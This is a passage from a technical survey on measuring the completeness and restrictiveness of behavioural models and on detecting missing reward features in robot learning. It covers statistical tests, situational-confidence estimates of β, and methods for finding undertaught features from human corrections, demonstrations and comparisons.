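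### Two ceilings for the Moral Machine

For a measure of accuracy, the noise floor becomes a ceiling. On the Moral Machine's dilemmas, the simple model of Agrawal and colleagues predicted 75.6% of decisions, their neural network 76.8% and their table lookup 80.4%. Guessing would get 50%. Measured against the table, the simple model's completeness is

(0.756 − 0.5) / (0.804 − 0.5) = 84%,

but against the network it is

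(0.756 − 0.5) / (0.768 − 0.5) = 96%.

With the first ceiling, a designer would keep looking for missing features, and with the second they would probably stop.

The table's ceiling is too high because Agrawal and colleagues tested the table on the same data they used to build it. The excess shrinks as the number of answers per dilemma grows. Suppose players were evenly split on every dilemma, so that no model could predict more than 50% of new answers. A table tested this way would still score 100% with one answer per dilemma, 75% with three, 62% with ten and 54% with a hundred, because the majority in a small sample is partly due to chance.

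The network's estimate of the ceiling is probably too low, since a better model might exist. The simple model's completeness is therefore between 84% and 96%, apart from sampling error. Testing the table on held-out answers to the same dilemmas would have removed the upward bias in its ceiling estimate, but rows with few answers would then have made that estimate too low.

Completeness also depends on how error is measured. Halving the normalised AIC values that Agrawal and colleagues report gives a cross-entropy loss of about 0.526 for the simple model and 0.500 for the network, compared with 0.693 for guessing. On this measure, which also counts errors in the predicted probabilities, the simple model achieves only 86% of the network's improvement over guessing.

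### Too few features or the wrong formula

A low completeness score doesn't show whether a model lacks a feature or combines its features badly. To test this for the imaginary coin flips, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017), in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, took features that earlier researchers had devised for such strings and used standard machine-learning methods, including decision trees, to find the best way to combine them. The resulting predictions were nearly as accurate as table lookup. The existing theories captured only about 15% of the possible improvement, so their main fault was the way they combined features.

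A table can also show how well a single feature could predict at best. Fudenberg and colleagues grouped the strings by their number of heads and predicted the average next flip in each group, which was 59% complete. The table allows any relationship between the number of heads and the next flip, so no formula based on that number alone could do much better. The remaining 41% requires information about the order of the flips. Predictions using only flips four to seven were 36% complete.

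### Restrictiveness

A model can also be nearly complete because it would fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang measure this in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020). They generate random patterns of behaviour that satisfy a few basic conditions, such as valuing a lottery more when its prizes are larger. They then fit the model to each pattern and divide its error by that of a crude rule. The average ratio is the model's restrictiveness, which is 0 if the model can fit every pattern perfectly and 1 if it never improves on the crude rule.

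The restrictiveness of a weighted sum can be calculated directly in a simple case. Suppose there are 50 motions, and each random pattern gives every motion an independent score with mean zero. A weighted sum of d independent features captures d/50 of the squared scores on average, so its restrictiveness is 1 − d/50. That is 0.92 with four features, 0.20 with 40, and zero with 50. With 50 features, the model could become 100% complete for any user, including one who cares about none of them.

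Testing on held-out answers about the same 50 motions wouldn't show that the model would fail on a 51st, because the fitted weights encode a score for each motion. The designer should therefore hold out whole motions as well as individual answers.

The table gives the results for lotteries with gains and for games.

| Model | Free parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 3 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
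| Prospect theory, probability weighting only | 2 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Expected utility | 1 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Noisy best reply to a random opponent | 1 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Cognitive hierarchy with noisy replies | 2 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

Three-parameter prospect theory averaged 71% completeness on random patterns, so its 95% on real choices is less impressive than it looks. The noisy best reply predicts real play well but random play hardly at all, which is better evidence that it captures something about people.

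Restrictiveness depends on which random patterns the researcher considers plausible. When Fudenberg, Gao and Liang slightly varied the distribution of these patterns, the restrictiveness of prospect theory ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. The gap between prospect theory and the game models is therefore more trustworthy than the exact value for prospect theory.

### Changes to the measures in 2026

Nobody can list the functions that a neural network or a language model can produce, so Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, measure the whole procedure that turns data into predictions. They give it n noise-free examples of a random pattern and test the prediction rule it returns. The result depends on n, on the training settings and, for a language model, on the prompt. They also divide the procedure's average error by the crude rule's average error instead of averaging the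 ratios for individual patterns, so patterns that the crude rule fits well no longer have an outsized effect.

On lotteries, a language model that predicted directly from the examples was almost exactly as complete as an agent that wrote and ran code, but much more restrictive. Prospect theory with two parameters was nearly as complete as both and even more restrictive. In a second application, to consumer demand, more elaborate economic models fitted simulated market shares better but did not give more accurate price elasticities. Similarly, a reward model could predict choices well but incorrectly predict how they would change with the cup's tilt.

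All these measures fit the model to the people it is then tested on. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) instead draws parameter values at random from a distribution based on earlier studies. Without fitting, prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness and expected utility kept 85%. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people especially dislike outcomes below their expectations, kept only 3%, so nearly all its success came from fitting. A robot designer could do the same with weights learned from previous users and score the feature set before a new user answers anything.

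Completeness and restrictiveness often favour different models, and neither measure settles how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, combines fit and flexibility in a single score, the description length:

description length = −log(highest likelihood of the observed data) + complexity.

The complexity term is the logarithm of a sum over every dataset that could have occurred. Each dataset adds the highest likelihood the model can give it, so a model that can fit many different datasets has a large complexity term.

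Cueva simulated answers about 50 lotteries from two theories with two parameters each, expected utility and the dual theory, which distorts probabilities but values money linearly. The complexity term was 1.88 for expected utility and 5.12 for the dual theory, so the dual theory was selected only if it made the data about 25 times as likely as expected utility did. When expected utility had generated the answers, selecting by description length recovered it in 99% of simulations, compared with 68% for cross-validation and 48% for two criteria that penalise only the number of parameters. All four methods almost always recovered the dual theory when it had generated the answers.

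For a designer who only wants good predictions, cross-validation's mistakes may matter less than these figures suggest. Cueva attributes the mistakes to unstable estimates of expected utility's parameters, and with 50 answers a wrong but stable model can predict better than the true one.

### Testing a named feature

Suppose the designer suspects that tilt matters. The likelihood-ratio test fits the model to the same comparisons with and without tilt and calculates

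Λ = 2(ℓ_with − ℓ_without),

where ℓ is the maximised log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to all the observed choices. Adding a feature can't lower ℓ, so Λ is usually above zero even if tilt is irrelevant. In that case, Λ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. To test k features together, the designer adds all of them and uses k degrees of freedom. With 200 features, the average value of Λ under pure chance is 200 and the 5% threshold is 234.

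If the new features do matter, Λ tends to be larger. Leaving them out raises the expected cross-entropy loss by about b²/8 per comparison when choices are nearly even. Doubling this and multiplying by the number of comparisons n gives the average increase in Λ:

λ = nb²/4.

For one feature, Λ behaves like the square of a normal variable with mean √λ and standard deviation 1. The test has an 80% chance of detecting the feature (80% power) when √λ is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, which makes λ 7.85. If b² is 0.1, the designer needs 4 × 7.85 / 0.1 = 314 comparisons.

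For 200 features, Λ has mean 200 + λ and variance 400 + 4λ. At λ = 55, the mean is 255 and the standard deviation is 24.9, so the threshold of 234 is 0.84 standard deviations below the mean and the power is again 80%. Reaching λ = 55 takes 4 × 55 / 0.1 = 2,200 comparisons. The last column of the table comes from the crossover formula, with b² = 0.1 in every row.

| Features added | 5% threshold for Λ | λ for 80% power | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for better prediction |
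|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 7.85 | 314 | 40 |
| 10 | 18.3 | 16.2 | 650 | 400 |
| 200 | 234 | 55 | 2,200 | 8,000 |

The richer model begins to predict better when λ equals the number of added features. With one added feature, this happens at 40 comparisons, where the test has only a 17% chance of detecting the feature's effect. A designer with good reason to include tilt shouldn't wait for a significant result.

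With 200 features, the order is reversed. With between 2,200 and 8,000 comparisons, the designer can tell that something is missing and still predict better without the extra features, unless they shrink the new weights. At 20 features, detecting that something is missing takes about as many comparisons as improving prediction with the extra features.

Testing the 200 candidate features separately has the advantage of identifying which one matters. Each test must use a level of 0.05/200 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm near 5%. At that level, about 810 comparisons are enough if a single feature accounts for all the bias. If the bias is spread evenly over all 200, detecting any given feature takes about 162,000 comparisons, and the joint test is much better.

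The figure of 2,200 is optimistic because it leaves only about 11 comparisons per weight, and a logistic model with so few comparisons per weight tends to produce larger values of Λ than the chi-squared distribution predicts. If Λ were 10% too large, it would exceed the threshold for an irrelevant set of features about a quarter of the time. To set a safer threshold, the designer can simulate choices from the short model, fit both models to them, repeat this many times and use the value of Λ that only 5% of the simulations exceed.

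### Testing without a candidate

A designer who doesn't know what the model is missing can still test it if users answer the same questions more than once. For each repeated question, the designer subtracts the model's predicted probability from each answer, coded as 0 or 1, and multiplies the two differences. The noise in independent answers cancels on average, so the mean product estimates the squared error in the predicted probability. This mean should be near zero for a correct model and about b²/16 for a misspecified one.

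This more general test needs much more data. With b² at 0.1, the mean product is only about 0.006, while individual products have a standard deviation of about 0.25. Detecting a mean that small with 80% power takes about 9,900 repeated questions, or nearly 20,000 answers, compared with 314 for a feature the designer can name.

Asking more people each question helps because every pair of answers to the same question provides a product. Ten answers to each of 220 questions give 9,900 pairs from 2,200 answers. But the ten people may have different preferences, and the test would treat those differences as noise.

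### What the tests miss

Measured completeness can be close to 100% while an important input is missing, because the table or network that sets the floor has the same inputs as the model. In the lottery data, for example, the error of table lookup fell from 65.58 to 55.45 when Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their answers to a few lotteries. The two figures come from different test sets, so the size of the drop is approximate. Prospect theory was about 95% complete both with and without the groups, and its original score did not show that knowing more about the person would help.

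The tests also can't detect a feature that never varies in the data. If both motions in every comparison have the same tilt, adding tilt leaves Λ at zero however much the user cares about it. If tilt varies but usually changes together with height, the test loses much of its power. In the earlier example with only height recorded, detecting tilt takes about 200 comparisons if the two are uncorrelated and about 1,000 if their correlation is 0.9. Showing the user a few hundred pairs that differ mainly in tilt would take fewer comparisons than collecting more of the same data.

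Completeness also depends on the mix of situations: the same model scored 68% and 97% on different games. It can be stable when the situations are similar. When Kleinberg and colleagues used their table of coin flips to predict strings with other symbols and lengths, the existing theories still achieved no more than 20% of the table's improvement. A robot that optimises its reward may reach situations unlike any in the original comparisons, and testing on held-out choices from those comparisons can't show how well the model will do there.

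A feature such as tilt can produce a significant result even if the user doesn't care about it. If the user likes the cup at a middle height and the model contains only a straight-line effect of height, any feature that varies with squared height will improve the fit. Adding squared height to both models before testing tilt rules out this particular explanation.

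## Detecting a missing feature from corrections and demonstrations

The tests in the previous section need hundreds or thousands of answers. Someone who pushes a robot's arm once, or guides it through a task two or three times, provides far less evidence. The robot has to determine from those few inputs whether any reward it can represent would explain them.

Most reward learning methods skip this step. The standard update for physical corrections treats every push as evidence about the weights. A Bayesian learner that keeps a probability for each possible set of weights also fails to detect a missing feature, because its probabilities add up to one even if every set is wrong.

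### Treating β as unknown

Designers usually fix the rationality parameter β in advance. In their 2020 paper on misspecified hypothesis spaces, Bobu and colleagues instead have the robot infer β together with the reward weights, and they call the inferred value situational confidence. If the features can express what the person wants, her behaviour should look nearly optimal for some set of weights, and β should be high for that set. Otherwise, her behaviour looks close to random for every set of weights the robot tries.

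To separate β from the overall size of the weights, the method first fixes the length of the weight vector w at 1. The robot starts with equal probabilities for all pairs of w and β. When it sees a demonstrated motion x, it multiplies each pair's probability by

P(x | w, β) = exp(β w·φ(x)) / Σ exp(β w·φ(x′)),

where the sum runs over alternative motions x′, and rescales the results to add up to one. Bobu and colleagues used 19 weight vectors, nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and 1,500 alternative motions. If the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every w, the robot flags the input as one that its features can't explain.

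Suppose the rewards of the possible motions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for one candidate w. A demonstration that scores 0.9 fits best with β near 10, which makes it 3.7 times as probable as under random choice. A demonstration that scores 0.5 fits best with β at zero, which is random choice, and a β of 10 would make it about one-fifteenth as probable.

In the cup example, the robot's only reward features are the cup's height and its distance from the user, who demonstrates an upright carry at an average height and distance. Weights that favour keeping the cup low, keeping it far from the user, or any mixture of the two give this motion a middling score, so a β near zero fits best for all of these weights. If tilt were also a feature, weights that favour an upright cup would give the motion a high score, and β would be high for those weights.

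A robot that flags a possible missing feature can stop and ask what the person meant, or ignore the input. It can also average over β when it plans, which automatically reduces how much it learns from the input. When β is zero, the demonstration is equally probable under every weight vector w, so the robot's beliefs about the weights don't change.

### A faster estimate for pushes

This calculation is too slow for a robot that has to respond while someone is pushing it. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, had already developed a shortcut for corrections. It compares the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

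β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

where u lists the torques she applied to the joints, u\* is the gentlest equivalent push, and k is the number of joints. Wasted effort suggests that she was trying to change something else.

Suppose a user twists the gripper of a seven-joint arm to right a tipping cup and happens to lift it a little. Her squared effort is 10 in arbitrary units, but a straight lift with a squared effort of 1 would have raised the cup just as far. The estimate is then 7/(2 × (10 − 1)), or about 0.4. If she had wanted the cup higher and pushed almost straight up with the same squared effort of 10, the gentlest push that raised it as far might have had a squared effort of 9, which gives an estimate of 3.5.

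The robot converts β̂ into a probability that its features explain the push, and multiplies the usual change in the weights by that probability. At 10%, the weight on height moves a tenth as far as usual. The conversion relies on earlier pushes where the researchers knew what people were trying to correct. It also depends on the spread the designer assumes for accidental changes in the known features. If that spread is extremely wide or extremely narrow, the robot treats every push as fully explained.

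To collect those earlier pushes, the researchers asked 12 people to push once on a robot arm carrying a cup to change its height, its distance from them or the cup's angle. The robot didn't learn during this stage. Afterwards, the researchers varied which features they assumed the robot's model included, so the same push could count as explained or unexplained. Estimates of β were close to zero for unexplained pushes and significantly higher on average for explained ones (p = 0.0017).

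That difference is less decisive than its p-value suggests, because the reported test statistic implies that whether a feature was known accounts for only about 2% of the variation in β̂. The estimates for explained pushes varied widely because not everyone pushed efficiently, so a low value from a single push could just mean the push was clumsy.

### Less unintended learning

Another 12 people then corrected a robot that learned as they pushed. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot's feature set included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Every participant tried both the standard update and the one that estimates β.

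When the feature was missing, estimating β brought the robot's motion closer to the desired motion, as measured by the features (p = 0.001). The learned weights also fluctuated less (p = 0.0025). When the feature was included, the methods didn't differ significantly on either measure. Participants reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they didn't feel that the robot understood them better or completed the task better. That makes sense, because the method can't teach the robot to hold the cup upright. It only stops the robot from changing the cup's height when someone corrects its angle. The 2020 paper reports the same study with the same statistics, so it isn't a replication.

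The researchers showed participants the desired motion and told them what to correct, so their pushes were more purposeful than those of someone who merely feels uneasy. They had also calibrated the method on the same arm with the same kinds of correction. That calibration has not been tested on an unfamiliar missing feature.

### Four tests with demonstrations

For demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 people to guide a robot arm from a shelf, past a laptop and down to a table. The researchers varied what they asked people to demonstrate but always gave the robot the same three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

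| Instruction | Feature known? | Single demonstrations | All 12 combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | High β on the right weights for 10 of 12 | Right weights, with β around 1 |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Lowest β, no preferred weights | The same, more clearly |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | Some gave high β on avoiding the laptop, others low β | Fairly low β, with avoiding the laptop slightly favoured |
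| Stay close to the table | Yes | No clear winner | Right weights, with fairly high β |

The method worked as intended in the first two cases, but human error still had a large effect on β. A good demonstration of avoiding the laptop peaked at β = 100, the highest value allowed, but two people passed too close to it, and combining all 12 demonstrations brought the peak down to about 1. Because the demonstrations came from different people, disagreement between them could also lower β even if each person was consistent.

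In the third case, the method produced a false explanation. From the new starting position, some routes that avoided the person's body also stayed far from the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred that people cared about the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop and demonstrated the shortest route around their own body. The method detected that a feature was missing only from their demonstrations.

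In the fourth case, the robot had the right feature, but a single demonstration looked noisy, which was a false alarm or close to one. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole motion, so the ideal motion went straight down and then along the tabletop. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which felt more natural, and the robot needed several such demonstrations to recover the right weights.

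### Why flexible models hide the problem

Bobu and colleagues consider the false explanation their method's biggest limitation, and expect it to get worse as the set of possible rewards grows. To see why, suppose a demonstration is unrelated to any of the robot's features, and each feature independently has a 10% chance of making it look like one of the top 10% of motions. The chance that at least one feature seems to explain the demonstration is 27% with three features and 88% with 20.

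More demonstrations help because the same feature has to explain all of them. With 20 features, the chance that at least one explains three unrelated demonstrations is about 2%. With a neural network that could represent 10,000 features, at least one would almost certainly explain all three, and it would take about six unrelated demonstrations to bring the chance down to 1%. Repeating the same route six times wouldn't have the same effect, because a feature that explains the first repetition would explain the rest.

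Learned features therefore make a missing feature less likely but harder to notice from a few inputs. Bobu and colleagues suggest starting with a simple model and switching to a more flexible one when β is low for all weights, though they didn't test this. When β is low, a robot could also ask the person to teach the missing feature with traces, as described earlier.

### Missing features and human error

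A low β shows that the noisily rational model fits badly, but the cause may be the model's assumptions about people rather than a missing feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't distinguish the two. For example, a user who misjudges how far the gripper extends may repeatedly carry the cup too close to the laptop. Her mistakes follow a pattern, just as they would if she were pursuing a goal that the robot couldn't represent.

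Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much a wrong model of the person can distort the inferred reward. They first showed that when actions are continuous, for any assumed model and any dataset, there is a hypothetical person whose behaviour is almost identical to the model's but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error in the weights exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two possible sets of weights.

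The proof constructs a person whose behaviour is slightly odd at exactly the actions in the dataset. A very narrow spike in the probability of one action barely changes her overall behaviour, but it can dominate the fit because the learner is trained only on that action. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

Their second result rules out such cases by assuming that, as the weights move steadily in one direction, the probability of an action may rise and then fall but can't rise again. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most 2D/c, where D is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, and c measures how sharply the log-probabilities curve as the weights change. Halving D halves the bound, so better models of people should lead to more accurate reward estimates.

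The guarantee can be too loose to use in practice. For example, Hong and colleagues bound D for a person who discounts future rewards more steeply than the model assumes. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and a discount of 10% per step instead of the assumed 5%, the bound on D is 100, which would allow almost any difference in behaviour.

Their experiments are more reassuring. In grid mazes and a spacecraft-landing game, they simulated people who were short-sighted, misunderstood how their controls worked or were still learning the task. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the human model. They also trained a program to imitate 10 real players of the landing game, who often crashed before reaching the pad because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the assumed model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the inferred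 position of the pad became more accurate.

The crashes also show how a learner can mistake an error for a preference. If it assumes the players are competent, it would tend to place the pad near where they crashed. But in all these tests, the reward had only one unknown number, and the reward model could represent its true value. Hong and colleagues therefore measured only the harm from a wrong human model, and their bound doesn't cover a reward that also lacks a feature.

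Asking for a different kind of evidence could help separate the two faults. If a user's demonstrations produce a low β, the robot could show her two recorded motions and ask which she prefers, so that she doesn't have to steer an awkward arm. If the features still can't explain her choices, poor control of the arm is an unlikely cause.

### Information that nobody recorded

A missing input, such as how full the cup is, can also produce a low β. If the recorded situation and the missing input together determine her choice, the missing input must supply at least as many bits of information as the entropy of her choices in situations that look identical in the records.

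Suppose she picks motion A in 70% of such situations and motion B in the rest. The entropy of her choice is 0.88 bits, so a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the cup is more than half full, could be enough to explain it. A choice between two options never has an entropy above 1 bit, so a single hidden yes-or-no fact could make any pattern of such choices look perfectly rational. The choices alone can't rule out this explanation.

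Hidden information is a less plausible explanation for apparent randomness in demonstrations. If someone appears to choose at random among 1,500 equally likely motions, the hidden information would have to supply about 10.6 bits per demonstration to account fully for the choices, far more than the fullness of a cup is likely to provide. The designer can't tell from the bound what the hidden fact is or whether it exists. That requires recording a plausible candidate and checking whether it makes the choices more predictable.

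### Features that demonstrations left undertaught

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use the variation between demonstrations to look for undertaught features, the ones a person neglected while teaching. If someone takes care to keep the cup upright but pays no attention to the laptop, the cup's tilt will be similar in every demonstration, while its distance from the laptop will vary widely.

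What counts as wide variation depends on the feature, so the researchers first simulate teachers who attend to it and teachers who ignore it. Suppose the distance from the laptop typically has a standard deviation of 3 cm with attentive teachers and 9 cm with inattentive ones. If the variances follow a chi-squared distribution, a standard deviation of 5 cm over ten demonstrations is about 3.4 times as probable with an inattentive teacher. At 7 cm, the ratio is over 100,000. The robot combines these ratios across features to find the most probable set of undertaught features.

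Wide variation can also mean that she doesn't care about the laptop, and the robot can't determine from the demonstrations alone whether that is the reason. It therefore names the feature, for instance by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. When it refits the weights, it gives the undertaught features a low β in the original demonstrations and a high β in the new ones.

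In simulations with four relevant features, this method recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. The benefit was smallest for the cup's height, because motions that did well on the other three features often kept the cup low too.

A study in which 12 people taught a real robot arm gave more mixed results. Participants gave extra demonstrations with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, or after being told which feature was unclear. Telling them the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other two conditions made it worse by 0.018 and 0.016. But without the separate β values, the demonstrations from participants who were told the feature also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When every condition used separate β values, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come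 from knowing which feature each demonstration was about.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replace the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, starts over on undertaught ones, and assumes irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then picks the comparisons it should learn most from, which tend to be about the undertaught features. In simulations, this improved the reward over standard question selection by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten.

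Telling simulated users to consider only the undertaught features helped at first but sometimes hurt later, because their answers no longer showed how to balance those features against the others. In a study with 12 people who answered ten questions per task, both the new starting point and the explanations significantly improved the reward. One participant also had trouble balancing features and was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest.

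In both user studies, the researchers told the system which feature was undertaught, so only the simulations tested whether the robot could identify that feature on its own. If the robot picks the wrong feature, it discards what it had correctly learned about a well-taught one.

These methods also assume that the list of candidate features is complete, so they solve a different problem than situational confidence does. If the user concentrates on keeping the cup upright but the robot has no feature for tilt, the listed features may all vary widely, and the robot would ask about the laptop and the table.

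A language model that shortens the feature list can remove a feature that matters to the user. In the first of the two papers, GPT-5.2 decides which features a typical person would consider necessary and is instructed to reject any whose importance is unclear. A user with an unusual concern, such as keeping the cup away from a particular bowl, would have that feature removed before the robot looked at her demonstrations. The second paper's method only assumes that the feature's weight is probably near zero, so enough answers to the contrary can still change that estimate.
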